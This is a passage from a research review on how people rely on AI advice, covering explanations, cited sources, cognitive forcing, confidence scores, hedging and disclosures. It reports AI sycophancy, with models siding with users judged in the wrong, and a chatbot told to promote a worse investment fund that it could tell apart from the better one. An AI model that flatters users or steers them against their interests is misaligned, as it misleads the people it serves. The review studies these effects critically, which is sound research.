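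Users may not realise this. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Three who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed.

People don't always read explanations closely. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that people trusted a nutrition app about as much with explanations that contained no real information as with real ones. This suggests that many users probably notice only that there is an explanation.

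Reading explanations carefully may not help, because the reasons given for a wrong answer can look as good as those for a right one. In a second study by Kim and colleagues, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the talk *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, Liao adds that people may be unable to spot signs of error and that explanations can distract them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that an AI can also be right for a bad reason, so someone who rejects the reason may reject a correct answer.

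People often accept an answer even when its explanation contains a warning sign. One self-contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures that imply about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 83% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when it contradicted itself, so most people still missed or ignored the contradictions.

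### More acceptance, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations improve decisions. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews. Participants were paid for each right answer and earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach just by copying the AI.

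On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlighted phrases explained the recommendation. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks. Highlights chosen by a person instead of software didn't help significantly either, so poor highlighting alone can't account for the result.

Two opposite effects lie behind the similar averages. Explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether or not it was right, so they tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The AI got 42 of the 50 reviews right. If an explanation raised people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on those 42, they would get 0.84 more reviews right on average. If it lowered their accuracy by 10 points on the other eight, they would get 0.8 fewer right, and the total would hardly change.

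*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from nine papers. People given advice with explanations were more accurate than people working alone, by 0.59 standard deviations. But they were only 0.07 standard deviations more accurate than people given advice without explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself. The results varied widely, and the analysis suggests that a new study could find an effect of explanation anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74 standard deviations. Some explanations may therefore help while others do harm.

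### Explanations from language models

The systems in those nine papers mostly offered highlights, feature weights or fixed rules. A language model can also answer questions about its advice, which might help people understand it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who each judged ten loan applications in a judge-advisor design. One group saw no explanations. Others could explore five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a scripted chatbot or a language model.

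The explanations made people less likely to stick to a right answer when the AI was wrong. The rate at which they did so, called relative self-reliance, was 57% without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the language model. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so these percentages are rough, but the drop is large. The language model group also scored worse than the other explanation groups on an objective measure of how well they understood the features behind the predictions. Average accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every group.

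He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. A fluent conversation may strengthen the illusion because users get an answer to every question they think of, but may not think to ask whether the recommendation is wrong.

Kim and colleagues' second study, with 308 people, separated the effects of written reasons from those of links to sources. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional language model whose responses the researchers had prepared using real chatbots. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

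| What Theta's response contained | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Without sources, explanations made people more accurate when Theta was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the earlier studies. They also made people more confident. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 recent works and similarly concludes that text and conversation often increase trust and the feeling of understanding without reliably improving judgement.

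*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is an exception. Explanations in that study had no significant effect on people's confidence, which averaged between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 with or without them, or on how much people said they relied on the AI.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more important exception. On LSAT questions, people scored 72.5% with explanations from a language model, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the AI's prediction. The explanations did more than increase agreement, since people accepted more of the AI's right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and also corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). Even with explanations, they failed to correct over half of the AI's errors.

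### Making checking cheap

The disappointing results may be due to most experiments testing explanations that saved people little effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes about as long as doing the task, many will accept the advice without checking it.

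Five experiments with 731 people tested this. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which were the hardest to solve alone, but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes too.

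To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a participant thinks a right answer is worth ten minutes of effort. The AI is wrong in one maze out of five, so catching every error is worth an average of two minutes per maze. Solving a large maze takes three minutes, which is too long to be worth doing just to check the AI. With a highlighted path, the participant can spend 20 seconds tracing it and solve the maze only in the one case out of five where the path is broken. Checking then takes 56 seconds on average, so it becomes worthwhile. A small maze takes only 15 seconds to solve, so checking was already worthwhile without the path.

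In the second experiment, some people received the path in words, such as "left, up, right". They over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who received no explanation. Both versions contained the same information, but the words took more effort to compare with the maze.

The third experiment made errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group followed the wrong advice. The group was small, but the result suggests that people reject bad advice when they can see that it is bad. Over-reliance also fell in the fourth experiment, when a right answer paid 50 cents instead of one. In the last experiment, people placed a higher value on the AI's help when mazes were harder or explanations were easier to follow.

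These results support the cost-benefit account, but the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because the researchers designed every wrong answer to come with a visible flaw. The reasons given for a mistaken diagnosis may contain no such flaw, and reading them would then take time without revealing the mistake.

### Making checking possible

Fok and Weld's main argument is that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one, and a good explanation likewise makes checking the AI's answer easier than working it out alone.

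Whether highlighted text helps a reader check an AI's answer depends on the task. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace as Ulm, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. She has to read the whole review to find out, which is the task she wanted help with.

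The same kind of explanation can also help a person check the answer to one question but not another. A highlighted path proves that a maze has a way out, but not that the path is the shortest. To check that, a person would need to see the shortest path to every exit. If the highlighted path is broken, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way out. No explanation can let a person verify today whether a prisoner will reoffend next year.

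Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanations didn't let people verify the AI's advice, and people who received explained advice failed to beat the better of the person and the AI alone. In five, the explanations did allow verification, and people beat that benchmark. In the other three, people also beat it, but they did so without explanations too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already public. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations without knowing the results.

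The 2026 LSAT result fits this account fairly well, because the question contains everything needed to judge an argument. A clear explanation can point to the relevant step, and the reader can check it. However, the written arguments in Bansal's LSAT experiment had no such effect, so it isn't enough for a task to let readers check the explanation. In the quiz tournament described earlier, Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

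Fok and Weld's account also makes it less important that explanations reflect the model's reasons. If an AI guesses the right exit from a maze and then draws a valid path to it, anyone can check the path, even though it doesn't show how the AI chose the exit. An exact list of a model's thousands of weights would describe the model faithfully but be almost useless to a loan officer. Faithful explanations matter more to a developer who wants to know whether a model will fail on new cases.

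The two accounts overlap, since Fok and Weld accept that partial help with checking can be enough, but they focus on different failures. A better layout or a higher reward may help when an explanation makes checking possible but tedious, but neither will help when the explanation contains no evidence about whether the answer is right.

### A chatbot that cites its sources

Links to sources seem to meet the conditions in both accounts. A reader can compare a claim with the page it came from, and opening that page takes less effort than starting a search. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that clearly helped when the AI system, Theta, was wrong. When Theta's answer had no explanation, adding sources raised participants' accuracy on those questions from 21.8% to 31.8%.

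Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. Those who did took about twice as long per question, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08. When Theta was wrong, they reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people clicked more. Even people who opened sources got most of these questions wrong, perhaps because they didn't find the relevant passage or trusted Theta's reading of it.

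Sources can also make an answer look credible to people who never open them. Participants reported this, and sources raised their confidence. This is harmless if the pages support the answer, as they usually did in this experiment. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that about a quarter of the citations in several AI search engines didn't fully support the sentences they accompanied. Those systems are now old, but users who don't click can't tell whether a newer one has the same fault.

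The cost-benefit account suggests putting the evidence closer to the claim. A chatbot could show the sentence it relied on beside each statement, so that the reader doesn't have to search a long page. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents a similar interface that matches claims with evidence for questions about research papers. Quoting the source works best for facts that a single passage can settle. If a tenant asks whether her landlord may keep the deposit, a quotation from the statute shows what the law says, but not whether the chatbot has applied it correctly to her lease.

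A design that minimises over-reliance can reduce the number of right decisions. People shown sources without an explanation did best when Theta was wrong, but when it was right they did worse than people shown both. If people behaved the same way with other chatbots, sources alone would lead to more right answers than both only when the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 77% with both and 71% with sources alone.

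### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing changes when and how people see the advice, so that they think about the problem before accepting an answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs with ordinary advice with explanations. They analysed data from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

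With ordinary advice, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table gives results for picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Ordinary explained advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
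| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced over-reliance by a quarter, and the three designs didn't differ significantly. But when the advice was wrong, people who were forced to reflect were still much less accurate than people without AI. Forced reflection also didn't improve overall accuracy, which suggests that people made worse use of correct advice. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

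The effect was also weaker for the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement. Here, forced reflection lowered over-reliance only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary advice. They also liked and trusted them less, though the difference was significant only among people with a high "need for cognition" (those who enjoy effortful thinking). These people seemed to gain the most from forcing. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11%, while the rise from 3% to 6% among the others wasn't significant.

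The gap in benefits between the two groups was smaller for picking the ingredient, where accuracy when the advice was wrong rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. So forced reflection can help people who don't enjoy thinking, at least with the simpler part of a task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might suit this group, since they liked forced reflection no less than ordinary advice.

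More reflection isn't always better. Samu and colleagues describe research on meal planning for people with diabetes in which reflective questions and feedback demanded more effort and so often lowered performance and trust. The clinicians in the studies described earlier all made a decision before seeing the advice, and they erred mainly by rejecting correct advice.

### Both sides, second opinions and training

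Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that decision aids should often stop recommending an answer. Under his proposal, "evaluative AI", a doctor who suspects pneumonia would see the evidence for and against that diagnosis, and could then ask about others. With no recommendation to anchor on, she would have to reach the conclusion herself.

Tests of related designs have shown little benefit. In He and colleagues' loan study, participants whose chatbot steered them towards evaluating the evidence were no more accurate than users of the ordinary scripted chatbot, and relied on the AI no more appropriately. But they still saw the AI's recommendation, so the study only partly tested Miller's idea. In Bansal's experiments, highlighting evidence for both possible answers also brought no significant overall gain.

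Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) had a language model argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. This reduced over-reliance compared with a one-sided explanation, but people did no better than with a search engine. Presenting both sides can make readers less likely to be misled towards one answer, but they still need a way to tell which side is right.

A second opinion can alert someone to a possible error by disagreeing with the first. Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin found in 2024 that people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation followed wrong advice less often, but also rejected correct advice more often. When people could choose to ask for another person's opinion, over-reliance sometimes fell without them rejecting more correct advice, perhaps because they asked mostly when they already had doubts. A second AI is less useful if it was trained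 on similar data, because it may make the same mistake and seem to confirm it.

Discussing the advice with other people can also help. In a study by Samu and colleagues, explanations helped groups avoid following wrong advice and improved their final accuracy, but helped individuals less. The groups took longer to decide, and the explanations didn't make them less likely to reject right advice.

Training has had mixed effects. In work by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a tutorial on an AI's limitations reduced over-reliance. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, a thesis by He (2025), covers two other approaches. The first, a tutorial to help people judge their own skill at logic questions, improved reliance among people who had overrated themselves but may have worsened it among those who had underrated themselves. In the second, people practised finding faults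 in an AI that detects fake reviews. Afterwards they relied on it less in general but were no better at choosing when to rely on it.

Teaching people where an AI makes mistakes is therefore more useful than teaching them only that it makes them. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial described earlier had received 20 hours of training and still did worse when some of the recommendations contained errors. A radiologist who learns that a model often fails on bedside X-rays can check those more carefully, whereas one who learns only that AI is fallible can do little except trust all of its output a bit less.

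### What the remedies cost

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven studies with positive effects on appropriate reliance, five with negative effects and six with no explicit effect.

| Effect on appropriate reliance | Studies | What the studies examined |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 7 | Cognitive forcing, explanations that set out a deduction, second opinions, reducing the effort of checking |
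| Negative | 5 | Difficult tasks, a poor first impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
| No explicit effect | 6 | Examples, feature weights, showing the AI's uncertainty |

The review's counts are not a success rate for remedies, because they include circumstances such as a difficult task or a poor first impression. The maze experiments appear under both positive and negative because lower effort helped, while harder mazes made things worse. The review also counts cognitive forcing as positive, although Buçinca's participants did not make more correct decisions overall. The pattern is still informative because the most common kinds of explanation, feature weights and examples, are among the factors that made no clear difference.

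Most of the remedies take time. In the loan study, participants spent an average of 22 minutes without explanations, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with the language model, without a significant gain in accuracy. *PaperTrail* cites research on language models in which removing direct answers or marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and didn't reliably improve appropriate reliance. A 30-second wait before each suggestion would add 50 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays, and she might spend that time on other tasks instead of examining the images.

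Outside an experiment, people can stop using a design they dislike. A hospital can make its radiologists record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but a company selling a chatbot to the public would find it harder to require a similar step, since its customers could switch to a competitor that answers at once.

Forced reflection makes people reject some good advice, and this does more harm as AI improves. In Buçinca's experiment, forced reflection raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by roughly 5 when the AI was right. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, forced reflection would add about 1 point to overall accuracy (0.05 × 19) and subtract nearly 5 (0.95 × 5). The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, but even a 2-point loss would outweigh the gain. Forced reflection could still be worthwhile if a missed error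 did far more harm than a rejected right answer.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only for the few decisions where it is likely to help. A radiology system might show most of its advice immediately, but ask for the radiologist's own diagnosis first when an image resembles those the model has misread before. This would take less time and annoy radiologists less than forcing every decision, but it only works if the system can recognise its doubtful cases. It could also backfire if radiologists learned to treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that the advice was safe to follow.

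## How an AI's stated confidence and manner affect reliance

A radiology system that can identify its doubtful cases could show a confidence score beside every diagnosis. A chatbot can express doubt in words, for example by starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but". Users may also judge an answer by its length, its friendliness or how much it agrees with them, though none of these shows whether the answer is right.

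### Confidence scores

An AI system's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence are right.

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. Suppose a model reads 200 X-rays, gets 160 right and gives every diagnosis a score of 80%. The scores are calibrated, but they don't help a radiologist decide which diagnoses to check. A second model also gets 160 right, but it gives 100 diagnoses a score of 95% and gets 95 of them right, and gives the other 100 a score of 65% and gets 65 right. Its scores are calibrated too, and a radiologist who checks only the low-scoring half will see 35 of the model's 40 errors.

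The second model is better at discrimination, which means separating right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect scores have an AUC of 1. The first model's AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, and the second's is 0.73. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models usually reach 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In its example, a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers must also withhold over half of its right answers.

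People seem to make better decisions when an AI's confidence does more to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, as an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found.

A calibrated confidence score leads to calibrated trust only if people notice it and respond to it in proportion. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, given eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants made a prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use a model's. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated.

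Participants who saw the model's confidence scores switched to the model more often when its confidence was above 80%. Between 50% and 80%, the scores made little difference, although a prediction at 75% deserves more trust than one at 55%. Participants who saw no scores switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores therefore brought trust closer to the model's reliability, but mainly when confidence was above 80%.

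Final accuracy didn't rise significantly. On a set with more doubtful cases than usual, the participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence. For example, suppose the model is confident on 50 of 100 cases and gets 45 right, and is unsure on the other 50 and gets 30 right. A participant alone would get 38 and 27 right. If she follows the model when it is confident and her own judgement when it isn't, she gets 45 + 27 = 72 right, but she would get 75 by always following the model. If she knew something the model didn't and could get 35 of the doubtful cases right, the same strategy would get her 80.

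Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants an advantage over one version of the model by withholding marital status from it and telling them so. This made no significant difference, but the model was almost as accurate without marital status, so knowing it may not have helped participants much. With only nine people in each of the eight groups, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

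A badly calibrated confidence score can do harm. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that people often trust an AI more when it reports high confidence, even if the AI is inaccurate at the task.

### What readers can tell from an answer

Chatbots don't usually display a confidence score, although a language model assigns probabilities to possible answers internally. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those probabilities with readers' confidence in the answers. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

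The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. On the exam questions, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Few of them knew the subjects, so they had to rely on the explanations, which conveyed little of the models' uncertainty.

In the second experiment, 179 people read answers that the models had written to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The answers also came in three lengths, from a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A" to a full explanation with a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely and also rose with length. Longer answers didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for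 the bare statements.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "not sure" when the probability was low. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Like the people predicting incomes, they could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. When readers chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Outside the experiment, someone who doubted an answer could look it up.

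### "I'm not sure, but"

Small changes in an AI's wording can greatly change how much people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The paper's percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact order of similar phrases means little.

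The language models Zhou's group examined rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted them to state their confidence, 47% of their confident answers were wrong on average. Newer models may do better, but any model that expresses certainty too often will mislead readers.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, four right and four wrong, adapted from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in 2023. One of these groups saw no hedges. For another, half of the answers started with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for the third, half started with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no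 AI.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answers | Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect on agreement and accuracy. Judging from the averages, these hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers from roughly 67% to 52% without reducing acceptance of right ones. People without AI still did best, because the AI was wrong half the time and 93% of the people without it searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw its answers without hedges.

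The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. People in the first-person group said they had used the AI's answer 57% of the time when it had a hedge and 73% when it didn't, and they searched the internet more after a hedge. Yet their own answers were about as accurate when the AI didn't hedge (73.6%) as when it did (75.7%). Seeing the AI express doubt about some answers may therefore have made people more careful with all its answers. That caution might fade if regular users found that the hedges were unrelated to the errors.

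#### Marking the doubtful part

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, or red highlighting on individual words, with darker red for higher uncertainty.

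More detail didn't make people more cautious. Highlighting words made them agree with the AI more often. The whole-answer and step-by-step scores didn't increase agreement, but lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the step-by-step scores also checked less outside the chatbot, such as by searching the internet or opening links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

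Perhaps an answer with few red words looked reassuring. The highlighting also reflected the probability of each word, not whether the claim was true. A model may give "doctor" and "physician" similar probabilities, which makes either word look uncertain even though the claim is the same. Villavicencio and colleagues used a different uncertainty estimate and graphic for each display, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences. The results still suggest that people can treat a display of uncertainty as a substitute for checking, even when it is meant to prompt them to check.

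### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively. Training on people's preferences can reward sycophancy, because raters may prefer a reply that tells a user she was right to shout at her flatmate, even if she was wrong.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

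They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or said they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table compares the average ratings given by people who got agreeable replies with those given by people who got critical ones.

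| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People also preferred the agreeable replies. In a 2025 preprint covering the first and third experiments, Cheng and colleagues report that participants rated these replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use the AI for similar questions. They rated the agreeable AI 6% to 8% higher for capability and reliability, and 6% to 9% higher for moral qualities such as integrity. Participants described agreeable and critical chatbots as objective at similar rates, so they don't seem to have recognised the agreement as flattery.

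Comparing the agreeable chatbot with the critical one probably overstates the effect of agreement alone. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Without a neutral chatbot or a group that had no chat, we can't tell how much the agreeable chatbot raised people's certainty and how much the critical one lowered it. The critical chatbot may also have been unfair to some users, since nobody had established who was in the wrong in the real conflicts. The experiments also measured only whether people intended to apologise, not whether they did.

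### Warmth and human-like presentation

A warm manner can make people like an AI without making them rely on it more. In Cheng's first experiment, half of the replies were friendly, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", and half sounded like a machine. The style had no significant effect on how right participants felt they were or on their willingness to make amends. It did affect how moral they thought the AI was and whether they would use it again, although both effects depended on whether the reply agreed with the participant. As described earlier, giving an AI adviser a name can also reduce people's aversion to it, but this is evidence about acceptance rather than reliance.

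Participants in this experiment read only one written reply, so the results can't show what happens after months of friendly conversation. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot may ask it about more decisions and so rely on it more overall, even if each answer influences them no more than before.

Human-like wording can reduce reliance. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one AI hedged in the first person, using "I" and "me". People agreed with it less than with an AI that didn't hedge and wanted to use it less, though they rated it about as trustworthy (3.86 out of 5, against 3.90) and no more human-like. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal". The hedges improved users' answers, but a company that judged the hedges by customer satisfaction might remove them.

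### Warnings and disclosures

Most large chatbot services display a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Such warnings can reduce trust, and Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced over-trust. But a notice that accompanies every answer can't show which answers are wrong, and neither can training that teaches only that AI is fallible.

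Telling people that advice comes from an AI may not weaken its influence. In Cheng's second experiment, participants read identical replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The label did not significantly affect how right they felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

Disclosing a conflict of interest should be more useful, because it gives people a specific reason for doubt. Greubel and colleagues tested this in their index-fund experiment, which ran in April and May 2026 with GPT-5 mini. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 chose a fund, and most of the others played advisers or banks. Both funds tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%. For someone investing 100 units at a time, B was better whatever the index did:

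Fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2

Fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2

For someone investing 45 units at a time, fund A was better, at 39.1 against 37.8. Investors chose their amounts before they saw the exact fees, so every choice of fund had a right answer. Without advice, 63.7% chose correctly.

| Adviser | Right choices when the adviser promoted the worse fund | Right choices when the adviser promoted the better fund |
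|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 34.4% | 87.2% |
| Chatbot, bank's interest disclosed | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Another participant, interest disclosed | 48.8% | 80.1% |

The disclosure didn't weaken the chatbot's influence, but it was vague. Investors learned that a participant representing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on the investors' choice, but not how large the bonus was or which fund would earn it. A statement that the bank earned more from fund B might have worked better. But in one test of a more explicit disclosure, cited by Greubel and colleagues, telling people about sponsorship didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's success at selling sponsored products (Salvi and others, 2026).

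Investors also had little to lose, because under the experiment's rules the better fund would have earned someone investing 100 units at a time about 6 pence more on average. People might examine the fees, or the bank's motives, more closely when choosing a pension. But low stakes don't explain why the chatbot was more influential than human advisers with the same kind of disclosed interest. The gap was smaller, but still present, in an additional test with 200 professional advisers. The chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments, but a language model used to rate the transcripts scored the chatbot's as more persuasive.

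The chatbot gave bad advice even though it could identify the better fund. When the researchers asked the same model which fund was better without telling it to promote one, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests. Herweg, one of the researchers, argues in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026) that transparency isn't enough, and that providers should have to align AI advice with customers' interests and submit to monitoring and audits.

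### What developers can change and what depends on the reader

Developers decide which fund a chatbot promotes, how long its answers are and whether training rewards agreement. They can also match a model's wording to its internal confidence, and improve how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Some of these changes may lose them customers, since people were less keen to use an AI that hedged and keener to return to one that agreed with them.

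People have to weigh their confidence in the AI against their confidence in themselves, as *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) points out. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence that people reported before seeing the AI's answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching when the AI disagreed. If half of the people at one level of confidence switched, about 37% would switch at the next level up. Switching less when confident is sensible only if people are more confident when they are right.

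A 2026 experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld examined how people's confidence in their own predictions relates to their use of AI advice. According to Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, 440 people talked briefly with another player and decided how much money to give that player. They then predicted how much the player had given them and rated their confidence. Next, they saw what they believed was an AI's estimate, which the researchers had set above or below their own, and made a final prediction. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, whether they took the advice depended less on how confident they were.

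Average confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among people who rejected the advice than among those who took it. People who took it may have felt they had resolved the disagreement, while those who rejected it still had an unexplained objection to their answer. But every participant saw advice that differed from their own prediction, and no group made a second prediction without advice, so some of the drop could have come simply from having to reconsider.

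If advice does lower confidence in this way, a radiologist who rightly rejects a false alarm might still order an unnecessary scan.

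## Whether people and AI do better together than apart

AI advice can make a person more accurate even when the AI alone would do better than the two together. Suppose a radiologist reads 70% of X-rays correctly alone, a model reads 85% correctly, and the radiologist reads 80% correctly with the model's advice. The advice makes her more accurate, which is called augmentation. But the two do not achieve complementarity, which means doing better together than either does alone. Because the model is most accurate by itself, a hospital that cared only about accuracy would use it without the radiologist.

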